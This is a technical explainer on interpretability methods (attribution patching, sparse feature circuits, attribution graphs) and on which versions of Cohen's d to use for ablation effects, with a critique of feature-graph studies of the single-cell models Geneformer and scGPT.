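$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\right)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues use $N = 10$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9 in equal steps. In the table, this means taking slopes at $A = 0, 1, \dots, 9$. In the threshold case, four of the ten slopes are 0.7 and the rest are zero, which gives an estimate of −2.8 against an actual effect of −3. More points would bring the estimate closer to the actual effect.

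Integrated gradients still estimate the total effect, but they need $N$ times as many gradient computations as attribution patching. They also can't be computed for features in successive layers at the same time, because moving a feature in layer 12 part of the way to zero already changes the features in layer 15. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients for their circuits.

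### How sparse feature circuits weight their edges

A sparse feature circuit is a graph of the features that contribute to one output measure $m$. Its nodes are SAE features and SAE error terms, and Marks and colleagues keep a node if its estimated average effect on $m$ is larger than a threshold. They then compute a weight for the edge from each upstream node $u$ to each downstream node $d$ and apply a second threshold. Between neighbouring components, such as a layer's MLP and the residual stream after it, the weight is

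$$\nabla_d m \;\cdot\; \nabla_u d \;\cdot\; (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

From right to left, the factors are the change in the source, the target's sensitivity to the source, and the output's sensitivity to the target. Their product estimates how much $m$ would change if $d$ were the only node to respond to the change in $u$.

Some of the influence of one layer's residual stream on the next goes through the attention and MLP parts in between, which have their own nodes. To avoid counting this influence twice, Marks and colleagues multiply the derivatives along each of those routes and subtract the products from the total derivative. In the linear example, the total slope of C with respect to A is 0.7, of which $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ runs through B, so the direct slope is 0.4. If the output is $m = 2C$, the edge from A to C has weight $2 \times 0.4 \times (-10) = -8$.

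The weight of the edge from A to C in a sparse feature circuit is in units of $m$, not C. If C had no effect on the output, the weight would be zero, however strongly A changed C. Edge weights in these circuits therefore aren't comparable with raw effects on a target feature, even for the same two features.

Marks and colleagues used the method to study how models predict "has" or "have" after phrases such as "The girl that the teacher sees". Their graphs had 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B. Both graphs showed two pathways. In one, features that detect whether the main noun is singular or plural promote the matching verb. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the inserted clause help carry that information to the end of the clause. The graphs were deliberately small, and mean-ablating everything outside them left each model with only 21% of its performance advantage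 over a fully mean-ablated model.

Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They gave it prompts like "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the model has to work out the task from examples. The features that detect the task were active earlier in the prompt, where an example completed the task. The features that carry out the task had about 90% of their activation on the arrows, just before an answer. When the researchers disabled the first group, the second switched off too. They measured the effect on other features rather than on the model's answer.

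### Pythia-70M's succession feature

Selecting nodes by their effect on the output can leave out whatever produces an important feature. Marks and colleagues traced a circuit for Pythia-70M's prediction of "4" after a list numbered 1, 2, 3. They concluded that the prediction involved two mechanisms, a general one that continues sequences and an induction mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text. The general mechanism depended on a layer-3 feature that had no arrows into it in their graph.

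With that feature's activation as the measured quantity $m$, Mueller found a chain of features that starts from punctuation, in addition to the chain of number features already described. A layer-0 feature is active on all commas, a layer-1 feature only on commas in lists of numbers, and a layer-2 feature on both the commas and the items of such lists. He concluded from these inputs that the layer-3 feature responds mainly to sequences of numbers, and less to ordered sequences in general.

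The omitted features affect the succession feature, which affects the output. But removing the omitted features may not change the output noticeably, because an effect on one feature often doesn't carry through to what that feature affects.

Mueller's graph also contained features for citations with a number in square brackets. He suspects they appear because the data happened to include many such citations, and don't reflect how the model usually recognises a sequence. He also warns that a graph of every local influence would be too large to read. His result is a single case in a small model, with labels he assigned by hand, and he calls it an anecdote. It still shows that an output-based circuit can miss features that influence one of its own nodes.

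### Attribution graphs

SAE features in different layers have MLPs between them, and an MLP's response to a change isn't linear. Ameisen and colleagues address this by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input through a sparse set of features. In the cross-layer version they use, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

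For a given prompt, they replace all the MLPs in this way and add the transcoders' errors back as constants. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output on that prompt, and each feature's score before its threshold is now a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

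Here $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the linear routes from source to target through the residual stream and the fixed attention. Each term $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is an edge weight. It is a direct effect because it equals how much the target's score would fall if the source were set to zero and all other features kept their values. In the linear example, C would have edges of weight 4 from A and 3 from B.

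Within the replacement model, these edges are exact for any step size, so saturation isn't a problem. However, they measure effects on the target's score before the threshold is applied. One backward pass per target gives all its incoming edges.

To measure influence through chains of features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths between two nodes. If $M$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the sum is

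$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The influence score differs from a total effect because it uses absolute values, so opposing routes don't cancel. Suppose $C = 0.4A - 0.8B + D$, with $B = 0.5A$, $A = 10$ and $D = 5$. A contributes +4 to C directly and −4 through B, so removing A doesn't change C. The influence score of A on C is still $4/13 + 4/13$, or about 0.62.

The scores still predict the effects of real ablations fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues ablated upstream features and measured the relative change in downstream ones, which had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the scores (1 would mean identical order). The actual changes were harder to predict. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

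Fixing the attention patterns leaves out any influence a feature has on where the model attends. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is presumably because it followed "Aunt" earlier. An ordinary ablation of a feature for the first "Aunt" would capture this effect, because the attention patterns can change. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to show how features produce the attention patterns.

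Attribution graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they don't show the suppression case from the table. Ameisen and colleagues found an example while studying why a model invents facts. Features for declining to answer are inactive when the prompt contains a known name, because features for known people suppress them. The researchers identified these features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name such as Michael Jordan and one about an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and examining features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

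Finally, each graph describes a single prompt, so an edge may suggest that a feature has a more general role than it does. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* built a graph for GPT-2 Small on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" looked like part of a comparison between the two years. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the feature promoted large numbers with no clear dependence on that year, and could promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790.

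## Cohen's d and the other statistics that summarise an effect

An experimenter who ablates a feature on 200 inputs gets 200 raw effects for each later feature. She has to reduce each list to one or two numbers to compare pairs of features or decide which pairs to connect with an arrow. The mean effect is in the target's own units, so a drop of 1.5 is large for a target that ranges from 0 to 2 and small for one that ranges from 0 to 50. Cohen's d removes the units by dividing the mean effect by a standard deviation. There are several standard deviations to choose from, and in ablation experiments the choice can change the result more than fiftyfold.

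### The versions of Cohen's d

The basic version, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares two separate groups, such as patients who took a drug and patients who didn't. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, follows Cohen in adding a subscript to show which version he means, and writes this one as

$$d_s = \frac{\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(n_1-1)\,s_1^2 + (n_2-1)\,s_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}}$$

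where each group has $n$ members, mean $\bar{y}$ and standard deviation $s$. The denominator estimates how much individuals within a group differ from each other.

An ablation experiment has pairs instead of groups, because every input goes through the network twice. The experimenter can divide the mean change $\bar{\Delta}$ by the average spread of the clean and ablated activations, or by the spread of the changes themselves:

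$$d_{av} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{(s_{\text{clean}} + s_{\text{abl}})/2}, \qquad d_z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

The two denominators are related through $r$, the correlation across inputs between clean and ablated activations:

$$s_\Delta^2 = s_{\text{clean}}^2 + s_{\text{abl}}^2 - 2r\, s_{\text{clean}}\, s_{\text{abl}}$$

If both runs have the same spread $s$, this simplifies to $s_\Delta = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, and so

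$$d_z = \frac{d_{av}}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

The two versions are equal at $r = 0.5$. $d_z$ is 2.2 times as large as $d_{av}$ at $r = 0.9$, 7 times as large at $r = 0.99$, and 71 times as large at $r = 0.9999$.

In psychology, the gap between $d_s$ and $d_z$ is usually modest. Lakens gives an invented example in which ten ratings of one film average 8.7 and ten ratings of another average 7.7. If twenty different people gave the ratings, $d_s$ is 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.726 and $d_z$ is 1.50.

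Glass's Δ divides by the standard deviation of only one condition, usually the one before the intervention. Lakens recommends it when the intervention may change the spread, as ablation does whenever it switches a target off. Hedges's g corrects a small upward bias, which lowers the film example's 1.13 to 1.08 but makes little difference with 200 inputs. Another version, $d_{rm}$, multiplies $d_z$ by $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ and equals $d_{av}$ when the spreads are equal.

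### Why the correlation is close to 1

People who answer the same question twice give somewhat different answers, because their mood and attention change. A network run twice on the same inputs without an intervention gives identical activations, so the correlation $r$ between the two runs is exactly 1. Ablation changes only one feature's contribution, and most of the target's variation comes from differences between inputs, which are the same in both runs. An input that activates the target strongly in the clean run will therefore usually do so in the ablated run too.

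This changes the meaning of $s_\Delta$. In a psychology experiment it combines measurement noise with real differences in how people respond, whereas in a network it reflects only how the effect varies across inputs. If an ablation lowered a target by exactly 0.001 on every input, $s_\Delta$ would be zero and $d_z$ would be infinite.

The correlation can be much lower when an ablation has a large effect, for example when it switches the target off on half the inputs. But a graph that covers thousands of targets will include many that barely respond, and $r$ is closest to 1 for those targets.

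### A large d from a 2% change

Suppose a target has these activations on five inputs:

| Input | Clean run | Ablated run | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 6 | 5.86 | −0.14 |
| Standard deviation | 3.162 | 3.163 | 0.055 |

The mean change is −0.14, about 2% of the clean mean. To get the standard deviation of the changes, we take their distances from −0.14, which are 0.04 three times and 0.06 twice. The squares add up to 0.012. Dividing by $n - 1 = 4$ gives 0.003, and the square root is 0.055. Then

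$$d_z = \frac{-0.14}{0.055} \approx -2.6, \qquad d_{av} = \frac{-0.14}{3.16} \approx -0.04$$

The correlation between the two runs is 0.99985, so $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ is about 0.017, and dividing −0.044 by it gives −2.6 again.

Both numbers are correct. $d_z$ measures how uniform the change is across inputs, and it is large here because all five changes are drops of similar size. $d_{av}$ is tiny because it compares the change with the target's normal variation, which is much larger than these drops. If every change were ten times smaller, $d_{av}$ would shrink to about −0.004 and $d_z$ would still be −2.6.

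In a linear network, $d_z$ would contain no information at all about the strength of an influence. If a target responds to source $i$ with slope $w$, ablating the source changes the target by $-w z_i$ on each input. Then

$$d_z = \frac{-w\,\bar{z}_i}{|w|\,s_{z_i}} = -\operatorname{sign}(w)\,\frac{\bar{z}_i}{s_{z_i}}$$

The slope cancels out of $d_z$, except for its sign. If a source has activations of 5, 6 and 7, their mean is 6 and their standard deviation is 1, so $d_z$ is −6 whether the target's slope is 0.5 or 0.0005. Thresholds and interactions between features break this pattern in real networks. But where responses are roughly linear, ranking one source's targets by $d_z$ mostly ranks them by how far they depart from linearity.

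Statisticians disagree about whether $d_z$ is inflated. Lakens cites Dunlap and colleagues, who call it an overestimate because a correlation makes an effect easier to detect without making it bigger. He replies that some questions can only be answered by comparing paired measurements. For example, researchers who study how much people slow down after a mistake compare response times just before and just after each mistake, and an experiment with separate groups could not replace this comparison. Ablation is similar because its effect is by definition a difference between two runs on one input. So $d_z$ is a reasonable statistic for an ablation experiment, as long as readers don't mistake it for the size of the effect.

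Other reasons for choosing $d_z$ have little to do with size. *Assessing the Evidential Value of Mental Fatigue and Exercise Research* uses it because it requires the same information as the paired t-test ($d_z = t/\sqrt{n}$) and because published papers rarely report the correlation that other versions need. An experimenter with access to the network can compute that correlation. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, reports both $d_z$ and $d_{av}$ where possible because they have different denominators.

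### Targets that are usually zero

SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so many of the changes in a list are exactly zero. Suppose an ablation changes a target by the same amount $c$ on a share $p$ of inputs and has no effect on the rest. The mean change is $pc$ and the standard deviation is $|c|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$|d_z| = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The size of the change, $c$, cancels here too. If the target changes on 1% of inputs, $|d_z|$ is 0.10 whether $c$ is 0.01 or 100; at 20% it is 0.5, and at 90% it is 3. If the changes also differ in size, $|d_z|$ is smaller. So a target that responds on fewer than a fifth of the inputs can't reach 0.5, however strongly it responds.

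For example, suppose a target has an activation of 5 on 2 of 100 inputs and 0 on the others, and ablating the source brings it to 0 everywhere. The target depended completely on the source, yet $d_z$ is only −0.14. The value of $d_{av}$ is −0.28, but only because the ablated run has no spread, which halves the denominator. Glass's Δ uses the clean run's spread instead and is −0.14. The share of inputs on which the target was active, 2%, and the mean change on those inputs, −5, together describe this case well.

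The number of zeros also depends on what the experimenter counts as an input. Kendiukhov (2026) reports in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* that cells in Geneformer's data have 2,028 gene positions on average. With 32 of 4,608 features active at each position, an average feature is active at about 14 positions per cell. If the experimenter treats each position as an input, nearly all the changes are zero and $d_z$ is small. If she first averages over the positions in each cell, most cells may have a nonzero change, and $d_z$ can be much larger for the same network and ablation.

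### Small, medium and large

Researchers often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels come from Cohen's work on statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects an effect that exists. According to Replication Index's *READER’S DIGEST*, Cohen calculated the power of 2,088 statistical tests from 70 articles in a psychology journal for a 1962 survey, assuming a small, medium or large effect. Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) tabulates how many participants a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of each size.

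Cohen's labels "small", "medium" and "large" gave researchers an effect size to assume when planning a study, before they had any data. Lakens calls the labels arbitrary and says the only reason to use them is that a finding is too new to compare with related ones. He also notes that a small d can matter a great deal, as with an intervention that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1. Correll, Mellinger and colleagues (2020), in *Avoid Cohen’s ‘Small’, ‘Medium’, and ‘Large’ for Power Analysis*, advise against using the labels even for planning studies, which is what Cohen made them for.

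Cohen's conventions fit ablation experiments worse than they fit psychology. A medium effect between two groups of people is a difference of half the standard deviation within a group. A $d_z$ of 0.5 is a mean change of half the standard deviation of the changes, which may be a tiny fraction of the target's normal variation. At $r = 0.9999$, it corresponds to a $d_{av}$ of 0.007. In his study of feature graphs, Kendiukhov requires $|d|$ to exceed 0.5 and calls this a medium effect by Cohen's conventions, but he keeps running totals of the changes, which suggests that his $d$ is $d_z$.

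An effect inside a network is better compared with other effects in the same network, measured in the same way, than with effects in psychology. There is no reason to expect typical effect sizes to be the same in both.

### Comparing d between sets of inputs

Dividing by a standard deviation makes d depend on how varied the inputs are. Suppose an ablation lowers a target by an average of 1.5 in each of two datasets. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first and 3 in the second, $d_z$ is −3 in the first and −0.5 in the second.

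This complicates the earlier comparison of two DNA-damage features, for which $|d|$ was about three times as large on K562 cells as on cells from healthy tissues. Kendiukhov considers the effect weaker in the healthy tissues, but those cells covered 88 cell types, while K562 is a single cell line. If the ablation's effect varies more across 88 cell types than within one cell line, $|d_z|$ would fall even with the same mean change. Comparing the mean changes in raw units would show how much of the difference is due to a weaker effect.

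### The raw mean and the percentage change

The raw mean change directly measures how far the target moved. Unlike d, it doesn't shrink when the inputs become more varied. Kendiukhov's SAEs, like those of Marks and colleagues, give every feature a direction of length 1, so an activation of 1.5 corresponds to a vector of length 1.5 in the residual stream. Raw changes in the features of one layer therefore share a unit, but they may be hard to compare across layers if the activations in one layer are much larger than in another.

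A percentage change gives the share of the target's activity that depended on the source, which is easy to compare across targets. Dividing the mean change by the mean clean activation is the best way to calculate it, and gives −2.3% in the five-input example. Averaging the five separate percentages gives −3.0%, because inputs with low activations count for more. The percentage for a single input is undefined if the target was inactive in the clean run, so percentages work badly for targets that an ablation switches on.

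In both statistics, changes of opposite sign can cancel, as they did in the earlier example of mean-ablation. The mean absolute change avoids this.

### Consistency

Consistency is the share of inputs on which the target changes in the same direction as the mean change. It does not depend on the size of the changes. In the five-input example it is 100%, and it would still be 100% if each change were a thousand times smaller.

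If the changes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, $d_z$ determines consistency, so consistency adds no information. A $d_z$ of 0.5 corresponds to a consistency of 69%. Kendiukhov requires a consistency above 70% as well as a $|d|$ above 0.5, and under this assumption the two conditions are nearly the same.

That relation fails when many of the differences are exactly zero. If differences are normally distributed, Lakens's $d_z$ of 1.50 implies that 93% of people who see both films prefer the first. In his ten pairs of ratings, eight people preferred the first film and two rated both the same. SAE features produce far more ties. The target that lost all its activity on 2 of 100 inputs has a consistency of 2% if the experimenter counts inputs where it was inactive as failures to change in the right direction, and 100% if she leaves out the zeros. She needs to state which rule she used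 and how many zeros there were.

### On-target and off-target change

An ablation may change the target only because it disturbs everything. A specificity ratio checks for this by comparing the change where the experimenter expects an effect with the average change elsewhere. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used one to test SAEs on a small artificial network whose true features were known. For each true feature, Bal ablated the SAE feature with the most similar direction, then divided the drop in the matching output by the mean absolute change in all other outputs.

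The median ratio was 169 with a good SAE and exactly zero with a deliberately poor one. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never became active when the true feature was present, so ablating them subtracted nothing. A ratio of zero can therefore mean that the source had no influence or that it was never active, so Bal reports each ratio with the share of inputs on which the source was active.

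Ratios also become extreme when the denominator is small. If nothing else changes, the ratio is infinite, and one of Bal's was −902.5, so he uses medians. Kendiukhov ablated 50 features in layer 11 of Geneformer and compared the change in the model's predictions for genes linked to each feature with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, but the mean was 8.98 and the maximum was 114.5. Kendiukhov also notes that the average change was 23 times as large for the linked genes as for the others, but positive and negative changes can cancel in those averages.

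In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which means no specificity. Kendiukhov suspects this is partly because he had to give every gene the same expression value in that experiment.

A high ratio doesn't mean a large effect. A change of 0.001 in the target is highly specific if everything else changes by 0.00001.

### Causal strength in bits

All the statistics so far describe changes in activation. Information theory offers a more general definition of influence, which also covers influences that change a target's spread without changing its mean. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) shows how an average can miss an influence, using a variable Y that is 1 if exactly one of two coin tosses, X and Z, comes up heads. Setting X to heads or to tails leaves the probability that Y is 1 at one half, so the average causal effect of X is zero, even though changing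 X changes Y for any fixed Z.

They define the strength of an arrow from X to Y by what happens when someone cuts it. Y's mechanism then receives a random value with the same distribution as X, but independent of X and of everything else. The strength is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the original distribution $P$ and the distribution after the cut:

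$$C_{X \to Y} = D\big(P \,\|\, P_{\text{cut}}\big)$$

In one of their examples, older people request a vaccine more often and it works less well for them. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random. For features, the experimenter would shuffle the source feature's activations between inputs and pass the shuffled values only to the target feature. This resembles resample ablation restricted to one edge.

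If X is the only cause of Y, the strength equals their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. Since this depends on the values X normally takes, Janzing and colleagues say it measures factual influence. They contrast it with channel capacity, the maximum mutual information over all possible distributions of X, which measures potential influence. A rarely active source could have little factual influence on a target but a lot of potential influence.

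The definition runs into trouble in a deterministic network. For a linear target with independent, normally distributed causes, the strength of one arrow is

$$C_{X \to Y} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{w^2\,\text{Var}(X) + \sigma^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $w$ is the slope and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in Y. A forward pass has no noise. If the experimenter includes all the causes of the target, $\sigma^2$ is zero and every arrow with a nonzero slope has infinite strength. Like $d_z$ in the linear case, the measure then can't distinguish a slope of 0.5 from one of 0.0005.

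A researcher could get a finite number by sorting activations into "on" and "off", or by treating features outside the analysis as noise. The first choice discards most of the information about size, and the second makes the result depend on which features she left out.

Strengths in bits don't add up like shares of a total either. If Z is a fair coin toss, X is a copy of it and Y is set by whether the two differ, each arrow into Y has a strength of 1 bit, and so do both together. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that the measure therefore doesn't attribute a target's behaviour to its causes. Janzing and colleagues say that the right measure may depend on its purpose. For paired runs of a network, the mean absolute change detects an influence like that of X in the coin example and takes much less computation.

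### What to report beside d

The table compares three invented targets. The first is the five-input example, and the second is the target that lost an activation of 5 on 2 of 100 inputs. The third has the same clean activations as the first, but the ablation changes them by +2, −2, +2, −2 and 0.

| Statistic | Small, uniform drop | Rare, complete loss | Opposite changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
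| Mean change | −0.14 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| Percentage change | −2.3% | −100% | 0% |
| $d_z$ | −2.6 | −0.14 | 0 |
| $d_{av}$ | −0.04 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Consistency, zeros included | 100% | 2% | undefined |

A threshold of 0.5 on $|d_z|$ would keep only the first target, which is the one that hardly changed relative to its normal level.

A study that reports d should therefore say which version it used and give the mean change in raw units, along with the target's mean and standard deviation in the clean run. Readers can then tell whether a large d reflects a large change. If the study also gives the ablated run's standard deviation, the standard deviation of the changes and the number of inputs, readers can calculate every version of d in this section.

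A study of sparse features should also report the share of inputs on which the source was active, the share on which the target changed, and the mean change on those inputs. The mean absolute change is worth adding if the effects have mixed signs.

These statistics don't require more runs of the network. Kendiukhov updates a running mean and variance of the changes after each cell, so he doesn't have to store every result. The same method works for the clean and ablated activations, and two counters per pair of features are enough to calculate the shares of positive and negative changes.

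## Feature graphs built with Cohen's d in two single-cell models

Kendiukhov used Cohen's d to decide which edges (arrows) to draw between features in four graphs of Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of their activity, while scGPT receives each gene with its measured activity level. Each graph starts from 90 or 120 source features. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) then traced all 4,065 active features in layer 5 of Geneformer.

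### From an ablation to an edge

The procedure for one source feature has six steps:

1. Run the network on a cell and save the residual stream after every layer.
2. Encode the saved activation in the source's layer, set the source to zero, and decode the feature list with and without this change. Add the difference between the two reconstructions to the saved activation, which keeps the SAE's error.
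3. Run the remaining layers from the edited activation.
4. In each later layer, encode the clean and the ablated activation with that layer's SAE and subtract. This gives the raw effect on every later feature.
5. Update a running mean and variance of each raw effect, then go on to the next cell.
6. After the last cell, calculate d and consistency for each target, and draw an edge if $|d|$ is above 0.5 and consistency is above 0.7.

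Step 5 uses Welford's method, which needs only two stored numbers per target. If the raw effect on cell $m$ is $\Delta_m$, the mean $\mu$ and the sum of squared deviations $Q$ become

$$\mu_m = \mu_{m-1} + \frac{\Delta_m - \mu_{m-1}}{m}, \qquad Q_m = Q_{m-1} + (\Delta_m - \mu_{m-1})(\Delta_m - \mu_m)$$

and the variance after $n$ cells is $Q_n/(n-1)$. For raw effects of −1, −2 and −3, the mean goes from −1 to −1.5 to −2 and $Q$ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 2, so the variance is 1.

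Kendiukhov counts consistency over cells, so he must have combined the values at each cell's gene positions, but he doesn't say how. The choice of method can change d a great deal.

The sources he chose seem to have been active in nearly every cell. Thirty sources and 200 cells require 6,000 ablated runs and 200 clean ones, and he reports exactly 6,200 runs for each of three Geneformer source layers. He reports 6,176 for layer 0, and may have skipped the other 24 because the source was inactive in those cells.

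### Which version of d the papers report

Kendiukhov defines d as the mean change divided by "the pooled standard deviation", which combines the spread of the clean activations with the spread of the ablated ones. But his procedure stores only the changes, which are enough to calculate $d_z$ but not a pooled d. The layer-5 paper describes d as a comparison between clean and ablated activations, calculated with the same running method. That description could fit either version.

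The size of the reported values also points to $d_z$. The strongest edge in scGPT runs from a protein-breakdown feature in layer 0 to a chromatin feature in layer 1, with a d of −8.19. An SAE activation is practically never negative, so the target can't fall by more than its clean mean. If −8.19 were $d_{av}$, the target's clean mean would have to be at least 8.19 times the average standard deviation of the two runs, which would make the feature remarkably steady. A $d_z$ of −8.19 requires only that the drop be about the same in every cell, however small it is.

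So the values in both papers are probably $d_z$, and the 0.5 threshold mostly selects changes that are uniform across cells. Neither paper gives the mean changes in raw units.

In a steering experiment in the layer-5 paper, Kendiukhov multiplied 14 features, one at a time, by up to 5 in immature immune cells and measured whether the model's gene predictions became more like those typical of mature cells. All three features he tested in layer 17 moved the predictions towards maturity in every cell, but the average shifts were only 0.001 to 0.0025, on a scale made from differences between cosine similarities. He concludes that late layers drive cells towards maturity, but questions whether shifts this small matter biologically.

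### Results under four conditions

The four graphs differ in the model, the input cells and the cells used to train the SAEs. The leukaemia cells are from the K562 line, and the healthy cells are from human immune, kidney and lung tissue. Each graph uses 200 cells.

| | Geneformer | Geneformer | Geneformer | scGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input cells | leukaemia | leukaemia | healthy | healthy |
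| SAE training cells | leukaemia | both | both | healthy |
| Layers with SAEs | 18 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Source features | 120 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Edges | 52,116 | 8,298 | 5,098 | 31,380 |
| Mean $\lvert d\rvert$ of edges | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Edges where ablation lowers the target | 80.1% | 79.9% | 89.4% | 65.5% |
| Edges with a shared annotation | 52.9% | 68.8% | 68.5% | 53.0% |

Kendiukhov concludes that individual features have stronger effects in scGPT. He suggests this is because scGPT's SAEs have fewer features per layer, so each one carries a larger share of the information. But a larger $d_z$ could also mean that the scGPT sources vary less from cell to cell. The means cover only pairs that passed the 0.5 threshold, so they don't measure the typical effect across all pairs.

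### Edge totals that don't match

The edge counts for Geneformer's four source layers don't add up to the total in the table. In the graph with 120 sources, Kendiukhov reports 73,769 edges from layer 0, 41,684 from layer 5, 30,981 from layer 11 and 18,438 from layer 15. These sum to 164,872, more than three times the stated 52,116. The scGPT counts by source layer also don't match, summing to 102,547 edges against a stated total of 31,380.

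The larger numbers agree better with the rest of the paper. In layer 15, for example, an average source has 279 edges into layer 16 and 336 into layer 17, which add up to the 615 edges per source that he reports for that layer. Perhaps the combined graph includes only some of the edges from each source, but he doesn't describe removing any. If it includes only the strongest ones, the mean $|d|$ in the table is higher than the mean for the full set.

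The count of scGPT's targets is also wrong as stated. He reports 1,960 distinct targets, 95.7% of the 2,048 features in a layer, yet one scGPT source feature alone has 6,494 targets. He probably counted features with the same number in different layers as one. The 95.7% therefore isn't comparable with Geneformer's 31.9%, which is a share of the features in all layers.

The layer-5 paper contains a different error. Kendiukhov attributes the 52,116 edges to 30 features in layer 5, but they came from 120 features in four layers. The mistake gives an average of 1,737 edges per feature, which he compares with 343 in his new graph. He suggests the new figure may be lower because he used fewer cells, though he also notes that he measured fewer later layers.

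Comparing the same pairs of layers removes most of the gap:

| Edges per layer-5 source | 30 chosen features, 200 cells | 4,065 features, 20 cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Into layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Into layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

The last column gives his edge total for each target layer divided by 4,065. The 30 well-annotated features therefore had about as many edges as the average feature, although many more results pass a threshold of 0.5 by chance with 20 cells than with 200.

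### Tracing every active feature in layer 5

Kendiukhov traced every layer 5 feature that was active on at least 0.1% of positions, measuring responses in layers 6, 11 and 17. He saved the clean runs and reused them for every source feature, which cut the computing time from about 20 days to 17.7 hours on a laptop.

The resulting graph had 1,393,850 edges, or 2.5% of the roughly 56 million possible pairs between the 4,065 source features and the 4,608 target features in each of three layers. About half the edges ended in layer 6, 32% in layer 11 and 18% in layer 17, so fewer targets passed the thresholds in layers farther from the source.

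The median source had 284 edges. Eight sources had none, and 72 had more than 1,000. Kendiukhov calls the features with the most edges hubs, and suggests that a small number of them act as bottlenecks for the model's information. The largest hub, which he labels "negative regulation of gene expression", had 2,138 edges. The second largest had 2,098, and its label refers to the step before a cell divides.

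The edges are less concentrated than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The 20 largest hubs have 32,044 edges in total, and the other 52 have between 1,000 and 1,327 each, so all 72 account for only about 6–7% of the edges. An edge count also doesn't show that information has to pass through a feature. Testing that would require ablating the hub and checking whether the effects of earlier features on later ones disappear.

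The choice of statistic may also help make a feature a hub. If responses are roughly linear, a source that is about equally active in every cell would pass the $|d_z|$ threshold with every target it affects, even slightly. The largest Geneformer hubs in the four-condition study fit this explanation, since their labels include Golgi organisation, RNA methylation and RNA splicing, which are basic processes that most cells need. They also fit Kendiukhov's explanation that disrupting such broad processes affects many others. Ranking the sources by their mean raw effects would help distinguish between these explanations.

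### Why hubs appear in layer 0 and layer 16

The five largest hubs in that study are all in layer 0, and Kendiukhov describes early hubs as broadcasting to the rest of the network. Layer-0 features also had more possible targets, because they had 17 later layers to connect to, while layer-15 features had only two. The Golgi feature's 8,028 edges average 472 per later layer, compared with about 1,600 for the largest hub in layer 15, which had 3,257 edges.

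The same problem affects the features with the most incoming edges. The top five, all in layer 16, receive edges from 88 to 93 sources, so he calls layer 16 a point where earlier computations come together. Only layers 16 and 17 could receive edges from all 120 sources. A feature in layer 10 comes after only 60 of them, so it could never have had 88 incoming edges. A fair comparison would divide each count by the number of sources in earlier layers.

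### Features without a biological label

To label the features in his atlas, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active and tested whether any process or pathway in existing databases was over-represented among them. Features with no match have no label.

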